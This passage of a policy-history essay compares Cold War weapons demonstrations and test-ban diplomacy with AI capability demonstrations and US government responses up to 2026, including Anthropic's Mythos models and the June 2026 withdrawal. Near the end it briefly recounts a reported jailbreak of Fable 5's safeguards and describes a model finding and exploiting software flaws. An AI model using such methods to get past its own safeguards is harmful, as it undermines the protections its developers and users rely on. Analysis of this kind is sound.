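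Khrushchev then used rocket launches as a substitute for the large missile force he did not have, and boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The boasts gave him influence for a few years because Western governments could not check them. But they also helped Americans who wanted a larger arsenal. By the time satellites exposed the bluff, the Soviet Union was further behind the United States than before.

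### Why the shock led to competition

Sputnik made the American government act quickly, but mostly to compete. This was partly because the satellite came from the Soviet Union, a rival, and partly because people drew such broad conclusions from it. Officials who thought the United States was behind had reason to fear that an agreement to stop would keep it behind.

Quarles told the council that the Soviet government had offered to carry American instruments on one of its satellites, and that "our disposition is to find a good reason to refuse". He said American instruments were better, so the United States would lose more than it gained. Christian Herter, the Acting Secretary of State, warned that the American position on disarmament might now be much harder to defend at the United Nations. Gaither's panel suggested that the months ahead could be the best time to negotiate, because the United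 States might never again be so strong. But the measures it proposed were almost all military. The diplomat George Kennan, whose memoirs Harford quotes, was dismayed that Sputnik had made the arms competition more dangerous and expensive just as the chances of negotiation were getting worse.

Proposals for restraint were also ready in 1957. That January, the United States had suggested that international inspectors supervise rocket tests, and in January 1958 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union use outer space only for peaceful purposes. The Soviet government said it would agree if the United States gave up its military bases abroad. So Kingdon's idea explains why prepared plans did well, but not why plans to compete did better than plans to cooperate. A likely reason is that Congress could fund a rocket or a scholarship on its own, but any agreement needed Soviet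 consent.

The three nuclear powers did suspend nuclear tests in the autumn of 1958, but largely because of concern about fallout, and the treaty keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit came nine years later. Sputnik is therefore evidence against the third premise of the demonstration argument. It shows that a visible achievement can quickly move a government to act after it has ignored or discounted warnings, and that if the achievement is a rival's, the government is likely to try to match it.

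## When nuclear tests led to restraint

The best cases for the demonstration argument are the suspension of nuclear tests in 1958 and the treaty of 1963, which ended American, British and Soviet tests in the air, under water and in space. Both times, governments limited testing after people had seen some of what the weapons could do. But public alarm grew out of an accident at a test that the American government had meant to say very little about.

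### The Bravo accident

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo on a coral islet at Bikini. It released 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT. Planners had forecast 6 megatons according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), or 8 according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). The usual explanation is that the designers expected lithium-7, the more common of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel, to contribute almost nothing to the yield.

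The planners also misjudged the fallout. *The Bravo Accident* describes a forecast that debris would take 12 to 15 hours to reach the nearest inhabited atolls and would by then have decayed to safe levels. But radioactive ash reached Rongelap, 110 miles away, within hours. The Americans took two days to evacuate 236 islanders. That May, a military study found that such a bomb could make about 5,000 square miles hazardous to human life.

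Ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23. The boat was 14 miles outside the area the Navy had closed, and the Navy had closed it to keep foreign observers away, not for safety. According to later research, the men received about 290 roentgens of radiation, while the American Atomic Energy Commission's limit for its staff was 3.9. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Burr and Montford are certain that radiation contributed to his death, but the National Security Archive's later account says only that it may have aggravated his liver disease.

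Bravo served as a warning, though nobody had planned it as a demonstration. The US government had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year, and it wanted to keep the word "hydrogen" out of public discussion. The secret came out when the *Lucky Dragon* reached port on 14 March. American specialists refused to tell Japanese doctors what the ash contained, but Japan had no atomic secrecy law, and its scientists analysed the ash and published the results. In Britain, the physicist Joseph Rotblat used their figures to work out part of the bomb's design, in which a layer of ordinary uranium produced much of the energy.

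Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, tried to calm the public at a press conference on 31 March. He then told reporters that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city.

### Nehru's standstill and the Russell-Einstein Manifesto

On 2 April the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on test explosions, even if agreements to stop making nuclear weapons had to wait. This would have required much less of governments than the Baruch Plan. Later that month, Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to end the tests near their homes, or at least to make them safer and pay for the losses. American officials called the suggestions "eminently reasonable", but the United States continued testing.

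The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against stopping nuclear tests in *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1954). They thought the United States was ahead, and that the Soviet Union could use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement. Eisenhower was more tempted by a pause. He complained in May that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", but in June he reluctantly accepted the military's advice.

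The philosopher Bertrand Russell published a broader appeal in London on 9 July 1955. Eleven people signed this Russell-Einstein Manifesto, including Rotblat and Albert Einstein, who had added his name a few days before he died. They cited the Japanese fishermen as evidence that radioactive dust could spread much further than anyone had supposed, and warned that a war with many hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They thought an agreement to renounce the bombs would reduce tension but would not hold once a war began, so governments had to give up war itself. Edward Teller had made a similar argument to Szilard in 1945 about the need to end war, but he gave it as a reason for using the bomb.

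The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides met from 1957. No government gave up war or hydrogen bombs, but Nehru's smaller request had a better chance of success.

### From fallout to the moratorium of 1958

The three nuclear powers exploded 231 bombs in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, by Burr and Montford's count. Strontium-90 from the explosions settled on grass, passed into cows' milk and collected in children's bones. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, though its own studies raised doubts. Volunteers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth at the end of the decade, and researchers outside the commission found that strontium levels rose with the testing. Adlai Stevenson had called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests in his losing 1956 presidential campaign, and in January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling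 gave the United Nations a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists.

The Soviet government had called for a test ban since the mid-1950s. At the end of March 1958 it announced that it was stopping its own tests unilaterally. It had just completed a large series, and the Americans were about to begin one. Even so, the announcement put Washington under pressure. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, warned his advisers in April that the country might lose allies such as Japan, Germany and Britain, and asked if better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

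Eisenhower also had new scientific advisers, whose standing had risen after Sputnik. A group under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that by the end of 1958 the United States should be ahead in nearly all sizes of weapon, and that it could verify a ban using monitoring stations, inspections and flights. The group's conclusions, which the State Department has printed, record no agreement on whether stopping tests would help or harm the United States militarily. Burr and Montford nevertheless treat the report as an argument that a ban would preserve an American advantage.

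That summer experts from both sides met in Geneva to discuss detection. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The next day, 22 August, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did. When Strauss objected, Eisenhower answered that the commission's policy offered "no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". All three countries hurried through more tests before the talks began on 31 October.

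The moratorium lasted almost three years without inspectors, but the talks on making it permanent stalled over underground tests, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. American data from late 1958 suggested that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic about detecting these tests, so the United States asked for more inspections. The data were misleading because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the mistake.

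By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit where leaders might have settled the remaining issues collapsed.

### The largest bomb

During the moratorium, American intelligence thought Soviet weapons were probably good enough for the country's basic needs. The *Special National Intelligence Estimate* judged that Soviet leaders would find more tests desirable but had no overriding need for them. On 8 August 1961, Kennedy's national security adviser, Bundy, passed on the view of Eisenhower's former science adviser that the Russians were "champing at the bit" and hoped the Americans would test first (Bundy 1961, *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy*). The Soviet Union resumed testing first, on 1 September, in the middle of a crisis over Berlin.

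Khrushchev announced in advance that the series would include a 50-megaton bomb. The United Nations General Assembly asked him not to explode it, but the Soviet Union did so on 30 October. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet Union wanted very large bombs partly to make up for missiles and aircraft that it considered less accurate and reliable than American ones. Announcing the explosion also made it a demonstration, but Khrushchev attached no offer to it. The United States had resumed underground tests in September, and it resumed atmospheric tests the following April. The two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

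Khrushchev's bomb was more than three times as powerful as Bravo but did far less harm, because its fireball never touched the ground and so produced much less fallout. If people had reacted mainly to explosive power, it should have done more than Bravo to advance a test ban. There is little sign that it did, although the test series it belonged to added to the fallout and so to the protests.

### Starfish Prime

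On 9 July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific to learn how explosions at that height affected missiles, radio and radar. In Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, people saw the sky change colour, and an electrical pulse put out about 300 street lights.

The explosion also released electrons that the earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt around the planet. This radiation was stronger and lasted longer than American scientists had expected. Over the following months it damaged or disabled at least half a dozen satellites, including Ariel 1, the first British satellite, and Telstar, an American communications satellite launched the day after the test.

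Seven weeks after Starfish, the United States and Britain proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Negotiators had already agreed in the spring of 1960 to include space, but Starfish gave the two governments a new reason to do so. Governments also needed to be able to detect tests in space. In March 1961, *Letter from Fisk to McCloy* had told Kennedy's disarmament adviser that the United States might soon be able to detect five-kiloton explosions up to about 105 kilometres above the earth, if research went well. Starfish exploded at nearly four times that height. The United States launched its first satellites designed to detect explosions in space in October 1963, a week after the test ban treaty took effect.

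The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 went further, with its signers promising not to put nuclear weapons in orbit or on the moon. After Starfish, both superpowers knew that a nuclear explosion in space could ruin the satellites they used to photograph each other. But an orbiting bomb was a poor weapon, harder to aim and control than a missile on the ground, so they gave up little by agreeing. Starfish probably made agreement easier without being the main reason for it.

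### The treaty of 1963

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both governments were more interested in an agreement, but they still disagreed about inspections. The United States had at first wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory. By the end of 1962 it was asking for 8 to 10, and Kennedy would have considered 5 or 6. Khrushchev offered 2 or 3 and would not go higher. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

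A ban that left out underground tests would not need inspectors, but Khrushchev rejected that too until the late spring of 1963. In June, after secret messages between the leaders, Kennedy called for a reduction in Cold War tensions, in a speech that Khrushchev thought the best by any president since Roosevelt. Negotiators agreed on a text in Moscow in July. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, and the Senate approved it by 80 to 19.

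Historians can point to several causes, and no single one explains both what the treaty covered and when it came.

| Possible cause | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of fallout | Why tests were on the agenda, and why the treaty allowed those that released little fallout | Why agreement took nine years after Bravo |
| The Cuban crisis | Why both leaders tried again in 1963 | Why the talks still failed that winter |
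| Better detection | Why neither side needed inspectors for the three banned environments | Why Khrushchev rejected the same limited ban until 1963 |
| Both sides had finished their most urgent tests | Why a pause was cheap after 1962 | Why American generals still objected |
| Worry about new nuclear powers | Why Kennedy wanted a treaty that might isolate China | Why the treaty let a newcomer test underground |

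Fear of fallout and ease of detection could each explain why the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere but not underground. Debris from an atmospheric test travels, so it harms people elsewhere, and foreign aircraft can collect it as proof of the test. The protests matter more for explaining why governments spent five years negotiating about tests at all, when their military advisers mostly wanted to continue testing.

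In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs still wanted "an energetic test program in all environments", so the claim that both sides had finished testing needs qualifying. Teller opposed the treaty, and the Chiefs accepted it only after the White House met their conditions on further testing and on monitoring the treaty. The recent tests had made a ban tolerable to the military, but only if it allowed underground testing.

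This was a large exception. About two thirds of all American and Soviet nuclear tests took place after 1963, nearly all of them underground. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. France and China refused to sign the treaty and together exploded more than 70 further bombs in the atmosphere. The treaty was still a considerable success for public health, because the two countries that had produced most of the fallout stopped adding to it. A 2001 study tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

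The Bravo test therefore only partly supports the demonstration argument. People saw harm, and governments eventually stopped what was causing it. But the harm came from the tests themselves, so governments could meet the complaint by moving the tests underground and keeping the weapons.

### The proposal to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test

Some American scientists had wanted to stop the hydrogen bomb before anyone had built one. In October 1949 Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed that the United States invite other nations to join it in pledging not to develop the bomb. They thought other countries could probably detect a violation, since nobody could get far in developing the bomb without testing it. Nobody had developed their proposal for Truman by the time he ordered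 work on the bomb in January 1950.

Vannevar Bush revived it in 1952. He belonged to a State Department panel on disarmament that Robert Oppenheimer chaired, with McGeorge Bundy, the future national security adviser, as its secretary. The first full test of a hydrogen bomb design, called Mike, was due on 1 November, three days before a presidential election. The panel advised postponing it and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test such a weapon. Its members gave several reasons:

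- The test would be a point of no return, and an outgoing president should not impose it on the next one.
- Success would prove to Soviet leaders that a hydrogen bomb was possible and push them to hurry. Debris from the explosion might also give their scientists clues to the design.
- The United States and its allies had more large cities than the Soviet bloc, and so more targets suited to such a bomb.
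- Each side could check a test ban from outside its rival's territory.
- The American lead in ordinary atomic bombs was large enough to make the risk acceptable.

Franck's committee had used the second reason in 1945 to argue for silence. The panel went further and wanted the United States to make an offer while withholding the test.

Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, replied that the Soviet Union would use a ban to catch up and then break it. He doubted that Soviet tests could always be detected from outside the country. He also thought that an American hydrogen bomb might frighten the Soviet government into accepting disarmament, which was a version of the demonstration argument. Bush took the proposal to Dean Acheson, now Secretary of State, who turned it down. At a National Security Council meeting in October, Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, suggested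 destroying the papers on it. The Mike test went ahead on schedule, released about 10 megatons and destroyed the island it stood on, but it did not frighten the Soviet government into disarming.

Thirty years later, Bundy argued in *The New York Review of Books* that a ban could have prevented these weapons only before the first test, and he regretted that the government had never explored one. He did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban. In *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989), Barton Bernstein is more pessimistic about the American side. He finds that the panel had almost no allies in Washington, and he has little doubt that Truman, who never saw the proposal, would have rejected it.

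Soviet evidence does not make the chance look much better. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) reports that the Soviet government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in February 1950, more than two years before Mike. So proof of feasibility did not start the Soviet programme, though it may have added urgency. Soviet scientists also seem to have lacked the equipment to learn much from the debris. By the autumn of 1952 they were less than a year from their first test, which Stalin would have had to give up.

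The device the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 had a different design from a true superbomb and a much lower yield, a finding by the physicist Herbert York that *Soviet Thermonuclear Development* supports. York concluded that even if the United States had done nothing until then, it could have matched the Soviet Union in time. If he was right, delaying the American test by some months would have done little harm, and even a small chance of agreement was worth trying for. Stalin died in March 1953, so a delay would have left the question to new leaders in both countries. Nobody can say what they would have done, though a year later Eisenhower was at least tempted by a moratorium.

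### Three conditions for restraint

The agreements that governments accepted had three things in common that the failed proposals mostly lacked: outsiders could see the harm, the ban was narrow enough for rivals to check compliance without inspectors, and the two sides were roughly equal.

| Proposal | Visible harm to outsiders | Checkable from outside | Rough parity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
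| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but as acts of war | No | No | Failed |
| No first hydrogen bomb test, 1952 | Not yet | Yes | No | Refused in Washington |
| Moratorium, 1958 | Fallout | Except for small underground tests | Closer | Lasted almost three years |
| Ban on all tests, 1963 | Fallout | Not underground | Yes | Failed over inspections |
| Ban in three environments, 1963 | Fallout and damaged satellites | Yes | Yes | Signed |
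| No nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Damaged satellites | Partly; others could track satellites but not see inside | Yes | Signed |

The two test ban proposals of 1963 are the most useful comparison because the same governments and leaders considered both. They failed to agree on a ban that required inspectors but agreed on one that did not, which suggests that being able to check compliance from outside a country mattered a great deal.

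The case that restraint depended on parity is weaker. In 1963 the United States still had about seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The two were equal only in that each could do the other terrible damage, and neither expected a few more atmospheric tests to change this. The Soviet Union was willing to sign a test ban while it was behind, as long as inspectors could not find out how far behind it was.

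The six proposals are also not independent evidence, because the same two rivals dominated all of them and the later agreements built on the earlier talks.

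## AI capability demonstrations and government responses

The men who argued in 1945 about how to reveal the atomic bomb were advising the government that owned it. Most advanced AI models belong to private companies, which decide when to show them and to whom. These companies also sell access to their models, so a company that alarms governments may also be advertising. Some companies have said that alerting governments was one reason they released or announced a model.

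### Releasing models to give governments time

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, first tried to alert people by holding a model back. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that could write passable paragraphs, but withheld the full version until November because people might use it to produce deceptive text. It said the delay would give researchers time to discuss the consequences, and suggested that governments start monitoring the technology. Historians of AI policy do not usually trace any government measure to GPT-2.

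By 2023 OpenAI was arguing for early release instead. Three months after launching ChatGPT, it wrote that a gradual transition to powerful AI "gives people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening" and to put regulation in place. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated this in a March interview quoted in New Atlas' *Sam Altman asks*. He doubted that people in power realised how much the field had shifted, and said giving the world time to adapt and pass regulation was "a huge part of why we deploy". Later that year he told TIME that the company had a responsibility to educate policymakers and "to put technology out into the world so people can see it".

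A New Atlas journalist wondered whether Altman was considering a "Hiroshima moment", in which OpenAI would release GPT-4 without safeguards and let the resulting harm force the world to act. The journalist admitted that this might be a misreading, and it probably was. In the same interview, Altman said he wanted to make mistakes "while the stakes are low", and that it would be scary to have nothing for years and then a very powerful system all at once. His position was milder than the demonstration argument, because he wanted governments to get used to weak systems before strong ones arrived.

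OpenAI published these statements after it launched ChatGPT, so they do not show why it did so. The GPT-2 episode suggests that the company had been thinking for years about giving society time, but in 2019 it drew the opposite conclusion about what to release. In 2023 Altman also gave other reasons, such as learning from users about strengths and flaws that his staff had missed. By then OpenAI had also begun selling ChatGPT subscriptions and had just secured a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft. A popular release served all these purposes, so the company's behaviour does not show which mattered most. OpenAI gave alerting governments as a reason for releasing models, but not for building them. It justified building them by their benefits and by its view that nobody could or should stop AI development forever.

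Within months of ChatGPT's launch, the United States and Britain had announced new AI initiatives and the G7 countries had agreed to coordinate on limits, according to TIME. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. But Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how his officials then mocked fears about AI for more than a year.

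### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including in every major operating system and web browser. It could also work out how to exploit many of them with almost no human help. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning, and did not say that it had built Mythos to warn anyone.

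Anthropic announced the model but gave access only to selected users, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* reported that about 40 technology companies had access. The announcement names eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) later counted roughly 50 in all. By June, the users had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

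Anthropic had briefed senior American officials before the announcement. Jack Clark, one of its founders, explained that "the government has to know about this stuff" (Cyber Daily, *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model*, 2026). The briefing is better evidence of motive than OpenAI's 2023 statements, because Anthropic acted before it knew how anyone would react. But its message to governments differed from the one Franck's committee had drafted. Anthropic argued that such abilities gave the United States and its allies another reason to keep "a decisive lead" in AI, and it offered defenders access to the model but did not propose that anyone give up such models.

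Rivals and officials suspected that Anthropic's warnings were a sales technique. Altman accused the company of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent critic of the company, said people always had to ask whether its warnings were a tactic, but he thought the danger in this case was "more on the real side" (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

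The accusation is plausible as an account of Anthropic's motive. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It lost some sales by withholding Mythos, though it planned to charge its partners once they had used up $100 million in free credits. But a company with a profit motive may still be telling the truth, and there was outside evidence of Mythos's abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, called Mythos a "step up" from earlier models and found that it could exploit poorly defended systems.

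### From a bank meeting to an executive order

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) names five attendees, from Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. The officials wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to defend their systems. They were probably acting on what Anthropic had told the government privately, since the public had only just heard of the model. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* criticizes the meeting for producing no rules, written record or public statement. The Bank of Canada met with Canada's major lenders three days later.

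The government was already fighting Anthropic in court. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to declare the company a "supply chain risk". In March a judge blocked Trump's instruction. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence at the bank meeting as a sign that the concern about Mythos was separate from this dispute.

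Many officials wanted to use Mythos. Bessent joined a White House meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. One official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the company was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and was succeeding. Another said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, was soon using it to search for flaws in Microsoft's products.

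Officials also began to control who else could use Anthropic's model. Around the end of April, the White House opposed the company's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. Officials cited security and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the government as well, which Anthropic denied. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that no law gave the White House this power and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. A few days later, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to show the Commerce Department their new models before release.

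Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, meaning that a regulator would have to approve each one first. Trump was due to sign a weaker order in May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony because it might slow American companies in their race with China. That draft would have let developers give the government up to 90 days of early access. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some in the industry wanted 14 days, and that the version Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30.

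The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins with defence. It directs agencies to protect their own networks and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily submit these models for inspection up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order also includes a promise not to stifle innovation and a reference to America's "global AI dominance".

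The order names neither Mythos nor Anthropic, but Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks Mythos changed the government's mind. The circumstances support this. The same administration had ended Biden's testing rules, and its new threshold measured hacking, which Mythos was known for. Hassett had also tied the government's urgency to the model within days of its announcement. But Clark expected other companies to have similar systems "in a few months", so officials might have reached a similar policy by the end of the year without Anthropic's warning. They also already had a Commerce Department office to review the models, which dates from the Biden administration and was then called the AI Safety Institute. Mythos therefore seems to explain the order's timing and its focus on hacking better than it explains the idea of early review.

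### The withdrawal of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, a version of its newest Mythos model with more safeguards. Three days later, the government directed the company to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the less restricted version. The ban covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw no way to comply except by switching both models off for everyone.

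Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that somebody had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. By its account, the method was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix it, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' models could also find. Outsiders have mostly Anthropic's version to rely on. If that version is right, the government had known for two months what Mythos could do, and in June it reacted to someone else's demonstration that the safeguards could fail.

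The earlier dispute may have contributed. Amodei had resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Politico reporting cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had recently called him "an ideological lunatic". But on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats this as showing that officials had not singled Anthropic out. It only partly shows this, because the government asked OpenAI but compelled Anthropic, and OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

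In late June, officials let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had added safeguards and agreed to let the government test future models before release. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

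A licensing law would forbid companies to release a model without permission. The June order states that it creates no such requirement, and another article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute. Yet ten days after he signed the order, his administration used export controls to take a model off the market. OpenAI had to wait until 8 July for what Axios called a "green light" to release GPT-5.6 widely.

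Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, makes the fullest case that companies now need permission in practice. He grants in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created a licensing regime, but thinks the steps together amount to one. He argues that using export controls against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the order, which suggests that the concern extends beyond the president's opponents.

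The administration reportedly finished the details of its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish them. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose institute had tested both Mythos Preview and the safeguards on Fable.

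"De facto licensing" describes the government's power well, except that AI companies have no assurance that they can read the criteria or appeal against a refusal, as applicants for an ordinary licence usually can. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported something closer to a real licensing law, with a power to block unsafe models under a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. Anthropic had helped to convince officials that its models were dangerous, and they responded with a power that had none of those protections.

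### Two events called Sputnik moments

Commentators have compared two AI systems to Sputnik because each alarmed a foreign government. The first was AlphaGo, a program by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go, four games to one. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Chinese authorities stopped live broadcasts of that match, so they were not relying on it to alert their own public.

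Two months later China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan, about $150 billion. Two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that Lee Sedol's defeat had been "a sort of Sputnik moment" for Chinese politicians. The investor Kai-Fu Lee made the comparison famous in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*.

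The advisers were in a position to know, but AlphaGo was not the only cause. The Chinese Academy of Engineering had begun studying a national AI strategy in 2015, and the Obama administration published AI plans in October 2016, which Chinese officials could read. AlphaGo probably helped a proposal that experts were already preparing. The 2017 plan promised laws, ethical rules and safety assessments for AI, but its targets and deadlines mainly concerned catching up with the United States and then leading the field.

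On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests of mathematics and programming. The widely repeated cost figure of under $6 million covered only the final training run of an earlier model on which DeepSeek built R1. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January. The next day the chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

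Trump took some actions that look like a response to R1 before most politicians had heard of DeepSeek. He revoked Biden's AI order on the day of R1's release and signed its replacement, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, on 23 January. In the following weeks the Navy and several other bodies banned the company's software from their devices. In April the government restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. It reversed the decision in July, when it also published an AI strategy called *Winning the Race*.

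R1 therefore gave officials a new argument for a policy they had already chosen, but it did not lead to more oversight. Three weeks after R1's release, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

### Four kinds of response

Governments that have seen a new AI capability can protect themselves against it, supervise its developers, try to get ahead in it, or do nothing. One policy can serve several of these purposes. The June order serves the first three, and a ban on foreign users can be both a safety measure and a way to deny rivals a tool.

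| Capability shown | Government | Defence | Oversight | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | All | None | None | None |
| AlphaGo, 2016 and 2017 | China | Little | Promised laws and ethical rules | Plan to lead the world by 2030 |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022 and 2023 | United States | Some work on AI-related security risks | Reporting of safety tests, revoked in 2025 | Easier visas for AI specialists |
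| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | United States | Bans on government devices | None | New strategy; chip limits, later reversed |
| Mythos, 2026 | United States, executive branch | Bank meeting, network protection, clearinghouse | Early access, limits on release | May draft withdrawn over fears of slowing American firms |
| Mythos, 2026 | United States Congress | None | Bills and a letter from senators, but no law by August | None |
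| Mythos, 2026 | Britain | Bank of England talks with banks and insurers | Government testing | None evident |

The table exaggerates how much each system caused, because it counts everything that came soon afterward and that officials or observers linked to the system. Still, where a system came from seems to have affected how governments responded. AlphaGo and R1 came from foreign companies, and the governments they alarmed mostly tried to compete. ChatGPT and Mythos were American, so Washington could supervise the companies that made them directly. Two cases of each kind are too few to establish a rule, and the new administration in office after R1 was hostile to oversight anyway.

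The quickest responses to Mythos were defensive. Officials could warn banks and repair software without a treaty or a new law, and the industry had little reason to object. No measure in the table stopped a company from building a more capable model.

### Bessent's argument against a pause

In September 2026, senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly warning that the AI race was moving too fast to be safe. Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If China pulled ahead in AI, he added, "then nothing else matters".

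Bessent took the danger seriously. He had called in the bank chiefs in April, and had said in the spring that AI might help somebody create something ten times worse than Covid. In the same interview, which Transformer summarises, he said that if America did not win in AI, "then it's game over". The warnings had convinced him that AI was powerful, and he concluded that America had to have the most powerful version.

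His argument holds only if China would refuse to pause and falling behind would be worse than the risks of continuing. It is strongest against a pause by the United States alone. It has little bearing on a joint pause, because the two governments would have to find out from each other whether China would stop if America did too. Bessent had said that Trump and Xi Jinping would discuss AI in Beijing in May, so he evidently thought talking was worthwhile, but in his September remark he treated China's answer as already known.

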